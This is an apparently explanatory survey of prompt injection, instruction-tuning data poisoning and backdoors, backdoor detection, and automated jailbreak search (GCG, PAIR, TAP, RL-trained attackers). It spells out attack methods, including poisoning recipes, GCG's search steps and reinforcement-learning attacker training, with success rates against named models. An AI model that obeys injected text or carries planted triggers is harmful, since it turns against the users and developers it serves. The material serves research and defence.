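David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads developers to expect an equivalent cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C wrote in December 2025 that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instruction and data. The post proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.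 Developers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

The argument behind this starts from the premise that instructions and data share one channel. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize it in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using one table for all text, so the word "send" gets the same numbers in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email.

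The next premise is that outside text enters the computation that decides what the model does. At each step, a mechanism called attention combines information from earlier tokens:

combined value = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted tokens

The attacker's text contributes to the model's decision to call a tool or refuse unless the attention weights on the untrusted tokens are all zero. Setting them to zero would also stop the model from reading an email it has to summarize.

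To keep such text from acting as an instruction, the model would have to recover where it came from. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is then:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the internal representations of the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a TV of 0.98, even the best method misjudges 1% of cases. The last premise is that finite training cannot check every wording or encoding an attacker might try. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection.

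The theorem relies on an overlap that is obvious for single tokens, but a model makes its decisions from later internal states, which also reflect position and context. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for those states, and training might make it very small. The property they prove unattainable is also an odd stand-in for security. It requires a model to make tool calls and refusals with exactly the same probabilities for any two inputs that mean the same thing. Even a negligible difference violates this requirement, yet a model could meet it by obeying every injection, however worded. The theorem therefore rules out that guarantee but doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. It also doesn't apply to designs that enforce the separation, for example by letting an outside program decide which tool calls to allow.

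Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a different argument that does not depend on the architecture. They start from the premise that whether a text is an attack depends on its meaning and circumstances. Their example is an emailed request for a travel refund, which states that the head of department has approved it. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know whether the approval is real, not that the email contains an instruction. An attacker can lie to an agent that believes all such statements, while an agent that rejects them all blocks honest requests, and no fixed rule avoids both errors.

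Researchers tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authorization to act. Two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing would score 0.5. The detectors were likely to fail because they saw only the email and not what the user had authorized, but any detector that checks only incoming text lacks the same information in use.

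This argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. It is weakest in assuming that the agent cannot check. An agent that could look up the approval or ask the department head would avoid many of these failures, though checking would take time. Human office workers face the same problem with fraudulent invoices. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with scams and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

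### Unforgeable labels and learned separation

One objection to the shared-channel argument is that software can make role markers unforgeable. Chen and colleagues point out that a well-written message library prevents text in a message from escaping or changing that message's role. Pant and colleagues are therefore too quick to assume that an attacker can always forge these markers.

An attacker may not need the real marker, because text that looks like one, or like the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request, can also mislead the model about who is speaking. A language model has to learn to separate instructions from data, whereas a database enforces that separation in its code.

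The stronger objection is that models can learn to resist injections well. Chen and colleagues trained an open-weight model against injections, and on AgentDojo an attack with 800 attempts per scenario succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios (ASR@800), compared with 78.8% for the best earlier model of this kind. Such a large improvement would not have been expected from the premises about shared channels, but it does not contradict them.

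Training models to separate instructions from data has not eliminated prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models resist over 99% of the attacks that people wrote for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition. But when they had teams of AI agents search for injections together and share notes, the agents found ones that reliably misled seemingly robust models. The evidence so far is consistent with training greatly reducing the risk, but there is no known point at which better attackers stop succeeding.

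### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of prompt injection depends on who has the authority to instruct the model, which is harder to settle when a user says "do what this email asks". *On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes that outside content may supply information and guidance for the user's task but cannot by itself authorize a departure from it. A user who tells the model to do what an email asks makes the email's ordinary requests part of the task, so the model should confirm a meeting if the email asks it to. The user's words also literally cover a request for the user's passwords, but hardly anyone would say the user had agreed to that.

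Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models track such delegation. They gave models the same emails under two kinds of user request, one asking only for a summary and the other asking the agent to reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied over 97% of the time when it should have. When the user wanted only a summary, it still replied to about half of the emails, including 49.8% of those that made no false claim of authority. A version trained to resist injections did worse, replying to 85.1% of the same emails. It may have learned to recognize the typical form of an attack but not whose permission counts.

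Chen and colleagues exclude cases like this from the problem they study. They assume that the agent knows which inputs to trust and should follow no instructions in the others. These assumptions make the test clear-cut, but a good score on it is no evidence that a model can handle delegation.

Many software projects contain a file that tells coding agents how to build and test the software, and the agents are supposed to follow it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that stored skills and memories are also instructions by design. These features would break if agents treated everything that arrives through a tool as mere data. Under the definition, the file is legitimate if the user or the project's maintainers wrote it, and an injection if a stranger slipped it in. Because the wording may be identical in both cases, an agent needs reliable information about who could have changed the file, which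 the text itself cannot provide.

The last case is an injected request that is harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one of the 100 scenarios by Kurakin and colleagues, the user books a tutoring session and the planted text gets the agent to record some health measurements. They count this as a successful attack, which fits the definition because it depends on who had authority, not on whether anyone was harmed. They also give two practical reasons. First, a model that refuses only harmful requests may be recognizing danger without being any better at ignoring instructions from people who lack authority. Second, harmless steps can combine into a harmful action. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

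Success rates from tests with harmless goals probably overstate the risk of attacks with harmful ones. Perez and Ribeiro found in 2022 that harmless strings were easier to inject, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a login code. Tests with harmless goals measure how well a model keeps to its legitimate instructions, rather than the chance that an attacker can do something like empty a bank account.

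## Poisoned instructions in the training data

An attacker plants a poisoned instruction in the tuning data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever it receives that instruction. A tuning example often has three parts: an instruction, a text to apply it to, and the right response. For example, the instruction might be "Is this film review positive?", followed by the review and the answer "yes". The attacker needs to change only the instruction.

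A word in the input text can trigger a backdoor, just as an instruction can. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) sorts backdoors by the kind of data that carries the trigger, and lists these two kinds separately. In practice, the difference affects who can set off the backdoor. Anyone who can post a review can put a trigger word in it, but the instruction usually comes from the developer or the user. To use a planted instruction, an outsider needs either direct access to the model or a developer who happens to adopt the planted wording, perhaps from a public collection of prompts.

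A poisoned instruction can have a correct answer, so a checker can detect the attack only by comparing examples and noticing that the planted wording always comes with the same answer. An ordinary mislabelled example has a wrong answer, which a careful checker can spot, and it doesn't let the attacker control when the model makes the error.

### Changing nothing but the instruction

Xu and colleagues tested this on four classification datasets: film reviews, forum posts that may be hateful, tweets expressing one of four emotions, and questions of six types. For each dataset, they chose a target label and replaced only the instruction in about 1% of the training examples (between 32 and 77), all of which had that label. They then tuned Google's FLAN-T5 on the modified data, repeating each experiment with three random selections of examples.

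The most effective planted instructions came from ChatGPT. The researchers showed it six examples with the labels reversed and asked it to guess what instruction could have produced those answers. The resulting instructions read like normal requests for the task but differed enough from the usual wording for a model to learn them as a separate signal.

With one attempt per test example, the attack success rate averaged 95.4% over the four datasets. The best attack on the texts themselves, which inserted words that tend to occur with the target label, averaged 46.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's on every dataset.

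Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models give instructions more weight than the text that follows. Their best evidence comes from testing the same sentence in three positions. The average attack success rate was 21.2% when the sentence was inserted into the text, 35.6% when it was added to the instruction, and 65.6% when it replaced the whole instruction. Replacing a single word of the instruction with a synonym achieved only 12.4%, probably because the new instruction was too similar to the original.

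However, replacing the instruction also removes the description of the task, so some of the errors may come from confusion. The main results include no rate for an unpoisoned model given the same replacement. But confusion is unlikely to explain the result on the fourth dataset, where the model classified 99% of questions about people, places and numbers as questions about abbreviations.

Besides affecting labels, planted instructions made models return an empty answer, and more than 90% of the time they made Llama 2 7B write a hostile sentence chosen by the researchers. Both outputs are fixed, so the experiments don't show how well a planted instruction can steer a long, varied answer.

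### Two kinds of transfer

An attacker can reuse a poisoned instruction on other tasks. Xu and colleagues took the instruction written for film reviews and planted it in the training data for the other three datasets, where it made little sense. For example, a model learning to sort questions was trained to answer "abbreviation" when given an instruction about reviews. On all three datasets, the reused instruction worked better than the best attack that altered the texts, and about as well as the best instruction attacks. One effective instruction may therefore be enough to poison a collection covering thousands of tasks.

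In the other kind of transfer, the poisoned model itself misbehaves on new tasks. The researchers poisoned a model on one dataset and tested it on 15 others that had played no part in the poisoning. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and naming the topic of a news story. When the planted instruction was present, the model often gave the target label from the poisoned dataset, even if the new task had no such label. This measure may be generous for yes-or-no tasks, since an unpoisoned model also answers "yes" some of the time. (When a jailbreak or injection transfers, by contrast, an attack text made for one model works on another that nobody has tampered with.)

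### Further training and partial triggers

A backdoor can survive when developers download a model and tune it on their own data, as many do. Xu and colleagues tuned each poisoned model further on each of the other three datasets separately, and the ASR never fell below 73% in the twelve combinations. The ASR of the backdoor for film reviews dropped from 99.3% to 78.9% after tuning on forum posts, but stayed near 98% after tuning on tweets or questions. The researchers call this no significant decrease, which understates a 20-point fall, though an attack that works four times in five is still serious. A likely reason the backdoors persisted is that the new data did not contain the planted instruction, so it did not correct the model's response to that wording.

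Some backdoors are easier to remove than others. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested one that produced rude answers and was triggered by the overall style of an instruction rewritten by GPT-4o. Further tuning of Llama 2 7B on 128 clean examples cut rude answers from 83.5% to 1.8% of test instructions. When the planted behaviour was refusing to answer, the same tuning cut refusals only from 87.0% to 50.5%, and it had almost no effect on rude answers triggered by a rare word. How well clean tuning removes a backdoor therefore depends on both the trigger and the behaviour, and a developer who knows neither cannot tell whether it has worked.

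A backdoor may also respond to only part of its trigger. Xu and colleagues planted instructions, then removed up to 90% of each from the end, and the attack success rate remained high. But for this test they had encoded or compressed the instructions into strings of characters that looked almost random. Even a fragment of such a string is distinctive, while the first few words of a normal instruction also begin many harmless ones, so the result is weak evidence about planted instructions in ordinary language.

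Later studies of other triggers do find that inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tried random subsets of its tokens. With a small Gemma model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can sometimes work too. This makes it more likely that someone will set off a backdoor by accident, but it also lets defenders expose one without finding the exact trigger.

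### Phrases and topics as triggers

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, put the trigger in the text. They tuned T5-based models on ten datasets, five of which they had poisoned to teach the models that any text mentioning James Bond is positive. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 tasks not seen in training. With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the texts. With correctly labelled poisoned examples, it misclassified 55.6% when there were 100 and 77.6% when there were 400.

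A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase shows why wrong labels are so effective. When it trains on an example labelled positive, the push on a phrase's weight is:

push = x × (1 − p)

Here x is how often the phrase occurs, and p is the probability the classifier currently gives that the text is positive. In a cheerful review with a p of 0.9, each mention of the phrase pushes the classifier toward "positive" with a strength of 0.1. In an obviously negative review labelled positive, with a p of 0.1, each mention pushes nine times as hard. An attacker who must keep the labels correct can still look for positive reviews that the model mistakes for negative ones, as Wan and colleagues did.

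The researchers also taught models to fail at any task involving the trigger phrase. Poisoned models responded with fragments averaging two characters, while unpoisoned models averaged 27. This attack was much more effective when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. With the same number of examples spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by at least 42.9 points. Ordinary instruction tuning also generalizes better with more varied tasks, and poisoning seems to work the same way.

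A trigger can be the topic of a request rather than a fixed phrase. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues collected ordinary instructions about Joe Biden and generated answers to them with an extra instruction to be subtly negative. They then paired the slanted answers with the original instructions, leaving out the extra one. A model trained on these pairs answers requests about Biden as if each included the extra instruction, although that instruction appears in neither the training data nor the user's prompts.

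With 52 such pairs among the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca 7B, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many pairs raised it only to 44.5%. Telling the unpoisoned model to be negative produced 11%, so poisoning this weak model was more effective than instructing it. With 520 pairs, the share of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but the share about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's views are easier to change on subjects that appear less often in its pretraining data.

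### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Poisoning studies usually report the poisoned share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on this share, attacks should become harder as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a certain string of characters.

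The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Again, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones.

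The number of examples that Xu and colleagues poisoned, 32 to 77, may therefore matter more than the percentage, which was 1%. One percent of a collection of a million examples is 10,000, but if the number matters more, poisoning a few hundred might be enough. However, nobody has shown this for planted instructions in a collection of that size.

| Study | What sets off the behaviour | Poisoned examples | Models | What remains open |
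|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A planted instruction | 32–77 per dataset | FLAN-T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2, up to 70B | Varied, open-ended answers |
| Wan and colleagues | A phrase in the text | 100 in the main test | T5-based, up to 11B | Modern chat models, and training with fewer passes over the data |
| Yan and colleagues | A topic | 52–520 | Mainly Alpaca 7B and 13B | More complex topics and hidden instructions |
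| Souly and colleagues | A string of characters | 250 documents in pretraining | 600M–13B | Survival through realistic safety training, and complex behaviours |

None of these models comes close to the leading models of late 2026, so the success rates cannot be assumed to apply to those newer models. Yan et al. and Souly et al. also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closest any of these studies came to attacking a commercial product. But the researchers supplied the whole fine-tuning set in those tests, whereas an outside attacker would have to get examples past whatever checks the developer applies.

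### Cleaning the data or the input

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. Wan and colleagues ranked training examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their labels and dropped the worst 6.3%, which removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, misclassifications fell to 35.2% and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. The filter works much less well if the model has trained for longer, because it has already learned the poisoned examples. After six passes over the data, catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

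Stopping training early also helped, because models learned the poison more slowly than the real task. After two passes instead of ten, the attack worked 21.4% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training pair and dropped those with low ratings. This removed most of the poisoned pairs in most of their tests, since a slanted answer does not match a neutral question well. Both filters rely on a mismatch between the response and the rest of the example, so they would probably be less effective against a planted instruction that suits the task and comes with a correct label.

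Other defences act when the model is in use. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ones. ONION deletes words that make a sentence unusually improbable according to a separate language model. RAP inserts an extra word and measures how much the model's prediction changes. If it hardly changes, a trigger may be controlling the prediction, so RAP marks the input as suspicious.

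Neither method did much against the planted instructions of Xu and colleagues. ONION lowered the ASR of the most effective type of instruction by only 0.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the dataset, because it looks for words that don't belong and a fluent instruction doesn't contain any. Kim and Lee found the same weakness in attacks that made Llama 2 7B give rude answers. ONION cut the ASR from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 96.3% to 80.6% when it was a full sentence.

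### Unlearning, preference training and clean examples

SEAM, an unlearning method, trains the poisoned model on randomly labelled data to remove the learned link between trigger and response. It was the only existing defence that worked well against the planted instructions, but it also made the model noticeably worse at its ordinary task, so Xu and colleagues consider it less practical.

They also tested the base Llama 2 70B model and the chat version, which Meta had trained further with RLHF. They measured each model's attack success rate with and without clean demonstrations in the prompt, which consisted of two correctly solved examples for each possible label.

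| Llama 2 70B | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Tweet emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base model with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat model | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat model with demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The chat model was harder to poison, but Meta had finished its RLHF before the researchers planted any backdoors, so the result doesn't show that RLHF removes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors that were already present survived supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

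Demonstrations require no retraining or knowledge of the trigger. They rely on in-context learning, which many-shot jailbreaking also exploits, but here the examples reinforce the intended task. They suit classification, where a developer can easily write a few correct examples, but a rate of 48.6% is still far too high for a filter that people depend on.

Newer methods try to remove the backdoor itself. In Kim and Lee's method, the developer plants harmless triggers in the training data, each leading to a string of random words. They hope the model will process these triggers and the attacker's in a similar way internally. Further training then teaches the model to answer normally when the developer's triggers appear, which should disable the attacker's as well. With Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, the ASR for rude answers fell below 1% for all four kinds of trigger. Answers to clean instructions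 worsened more with Qwen3 8B, where between 77% and 81% were good, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model. The researchers poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than a real attacker could expect to control, and it is unclear how well the method would work against a few dozen planted instructions.

Chen and colleagues train a second model on a small clean dataset and merge it into the suspect model. They also include evidence in the prompt that contradicts the backdoor. They report that the attack success rate fell by up to 98%, with accuracy on clean data above 90%.

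### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot see its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, then generates text under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Many poisoned models then output their poisoned examples, including the trigger.

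The scanner collects recurring fragments and tests each one by placing it before ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from normal. The attention weights also change, since the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, a more varied behaviour. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner only detects backdoors, and a clean result does not guarantee that a model has none.

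A backdoor that responds to meaning leaves no fixed string to recite. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a trusted public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore suspicious:

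score = Σ over layers of the distance between the two models' internal values

One of their test models had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a variant of this score, prompts that triggered it were 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses were 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, with triggering prompts at 7.0 and near misses at 3.7. The researchers also tried to hide the backdoor by training a suspect model to keep its internal values close to the public model's, but they could not hide it this way without weakening it. The method needs a clean public model and test prompts reasonably close to the unknown trigger. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorization, but the researchers found only weak signs of it in their own backdoor.

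Recovering a meaning-based trigger remains difficult even when the defender already knows the bad behaviour it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case, and their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

Finding where a model recognizes a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

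The most recent paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method named a correct token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It found 0 of 16 when the attacker knew the method and trained the backdoor into parts of the model that the scan did not cover, so tests that leave out the attacker's response can overstate how well a defense works.

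## Attack prompts found by automatic search

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data must find wording that works on the model as it is. People do this by hand, but software can try far more wordings. Every automatic method repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the scores to decide what to try next.

The hard part of automatic search is usually deciding how to score candidate prompts. Scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure works poorly against a well-defended model, because almost every candidate scores 0 and the search can't tell which changes help. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that can improve before an attack succeeds, such as the probability that the model opens its answer in a certain way, or another model's rating of how close the attempt came to succeeding.

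### Small rewordings of harmless prompts

Search can also find weaknesses that have nothing to do with refusals. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, looked for small changes to a prompt that make a model worse at ordinary tasks, such as classifying film reviews, translating or solving mathematics problems. (The benchmark's original name was PromptBench, which the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) still uses. The name now also belongs to a general evaluation library, the subject of *PromptBench* (2023).)

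Every example in a test set comes with the same instruction, the prompt, so one bad change to it can spoil the answers to hundreds of examples. The goal is to find the change that causes the most error over the whole set while keeping the prompt's meaning roughly intact. Zhu and colleagues tried changes at four levels, with two methods for each level except the semantic one.

| Level | What changes | Average performance drop rate |
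|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos, such as added, missing or swapped letters | 17% and 21% |
| Word | Synonyms, or other words that fit the context | 31% and 33% |
| Sentence | An irrelevant statement or random string at the end | 11% and 12% |
| Semantic | Prompts composed in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

The performance drop rate measures the loss relative to how well the model did before:

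performance drop rate = 1 − (score with changed prompt ÷ score with original prompt)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A fall from 40% to 20% is also 20 points, but the rate is 50%, because the model has lost half of what it could do. A negative rate means the change helped. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level changes, but the results support at most 33%.)

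The drop varied widely between models. Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chat model, lost 69% of its performance on average, while GPT-4 lost 8%. The GPT-4 figure is hard to interpret because the researchers reused prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT, and GPT-4 may have different weak spots. Searching on GPT-4 itself was too expensive, since each search took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

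Zhu and colleagues changed prompts to imitate the mistakes ordinary users make, and at least 85% of the people who checked the changed prompts found them acceptable. The results show that these models reacted to differences in wording that a reader would hardly notice, and a search for jailbreaks relies on this sensitivity. The changed prompts aren't attacks in the sense of the earlier sections, because they don't override anyone's instructions.

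### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this kind of search to overcome refusals. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds after a forbidden request without changing the request.

The search targets an opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. As with prefilling, a harmful opening is often enough to make the model produce the rest of the answer. The search doesn't target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and any one of them would fit only one request. The target includes the repetition because a suffix could produce a word of agreement alone by changing the subject to something harmless.

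The score, called the loss, is lower when the target opening is more likely:

loss = −log P(target opening | request + suffix)

P is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. The loss falls when the opening's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a count of successes would barely change because the model still refuses almost every time.

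The search is difficult because there are so many possible suffixes. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token changes, far too many to test at every step. An attacker with access to the weights can use gradients to narrow them down. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if the token in some position became slightly more like another token. Tokens must be swapped whole, so this rate only estimates the effect of a swap.

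One step of GCG, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used, goes like this:

1. Compute the gradients for every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. Pick 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 new suffixes and compute the true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there.

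As an invented example, suppose the target opening currently has a probability of 0.1% and the random pick contains only three swaps, to tokens A, B and C.

| Suffix | Loss predicted from the gradient | True probability of the opening | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| With token A | 4.9 | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| With token B | 5.4 | 2% | 3.9 |
| With token C | 6.0 | 0.05% | 7.6 |

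The gradient ranks A highest, but GCG keeps B because it chooses by the true loss. C looked promising but would have increased the loss. This step raises the probability of the opening to only 2%, but that is 20 times what it was before, and the search has hundreds of steps left. The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best available swap, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

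An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two, using the same number of model runs, on the hard task of making a model output one exact harmful string. With Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

To find a universal suffix, one that works with many requests, GCG adds up the losses:

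total loss = loss for request 1 + loss for request 2 + … + loss for request m

It combines the gradients in the same way, after scaling them so that no single request dominates. It also starts with one request and brings in the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all of them from the start. (Adding the losses of several models can likewise produce suffixes that work on models outside the search, with very uneven success.)

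Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to find a suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat that worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones. When they ran a separate search for each request, they succeeded on only 56%. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found a smaller difference in the same direction for injections, and they suggest that searching over several tasks at once helps the search escape dead ends. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, so their rates don't measure how useful the answers were.

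GCG is also expensive. At 500 steps of 512 candidates, one suffix takes 256,000 evaluations. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, avoid testing swaps one at a time. Each position in their suffix holds a mixture of all tokens, with weights that sum to 1, and every step adjusts all the positions together:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−step size × gradient)

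The software gives more weight to tokens that would lower the loss, and at the end of each step it selects the token with the most weight in each position. Biswas and colleagues report higher success rates and faster progress than three earlier methods on five open-weight models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), another paper on gradient attacks, reports fewer steps and more successes. Its larger test models have about 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

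### Search by another language model

PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack from the jailbreak tax tests, needs no access to the target model's weights. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model revises its prompt in response. PAIR changes the pretext or framing of the request, as a person would, whereas GCG swaps tokens without regard to meaning.

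*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that PAIR often succeeds within a few dozen queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the improvement in query efficiency over GCG at more than 250-fold. PAIR also doesn't require special hardware. But Chao and colleagues found that it was much less successful against Llama 2 and the first two generations of Claude, which had stronger safety training than the other models they attacked. GCG did well against Llama 2, at least when the attacker had the model's weights.

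*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single line of revisions with a tree, in a method called TAP. In each round, the attacking model writes several variants of each prompt kept from the previous round. A second model discards variants that look unlikely to work before they reach the target, which saves queries. The target answers the rest, and only the best-scoring prompts are kept for the next round. TAP found working jailbreaks for more than 80% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, counting a request as a success if any prompt in its search worked.

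Genetic search, another black-box approach, keeps a population of texts, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. Lapid and colleagues used it to find universal jailbreak prompts. According to *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), some of their prompts were unreadable and would probably be easy to block. More recent versions, usually called evolutionary search, use a language model to alter the texts, which avoids much of this problem.

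All these searches depend on the judge. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to injections and compared its judge, GPT-5-mini, with AgentDojo's own checks. When the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the judge identified every successful attempt, but only 52.3% of the attempts it rated successful had worked. A search guided by such scores will put some of its effort into attempts that only appear to work.

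The attacking model can also refuse to help. In the same experiments, GPT-5-mini sometimes returned nothing, refused, or wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection's text. Presenting the work as a defensive security test and giving low scores to texts that made the target refuse reduced these failures from about 47% to 23%. The more capable GPT-5 refused less often.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

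An attacking model in PAIR or TAP starts from scratch with each new request. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so it improves with training. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained such an attacker, RL-Hammer, from Llama 3.1 8B. It receives a goal, such as unlocking a door, and writes an injection. Software then places the injection in a tool's output and checks whether the target calls the right tool with the right details. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

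The attacker writes eight injections for each goal, and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training makes texts like the successful one more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn. This happened at first with well-defended targets, where the success rate stayed close to zero however long the training ran.

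Wen and colleagues trained the attacker against two models at once, an easy target and a robust one. An injection earns the full reward if it works on both and part of it if it works on only one. The attacker soon learns to beat the easy model, and a few of the strategies it tries also work on the robust one, which provides the first useful signal for attacking that model. An attacker trained only on the easy model had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 98% for one trained on both. The researchers also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, since the attacker doesn't have to be good at anything except writing injections.

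The attackers were tested on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, one that the user's task requires and one that the attack tries to make it use. Each rate is per attempt, for an attacker trained against the model it attacks.

| Target | Best handwritten injection | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
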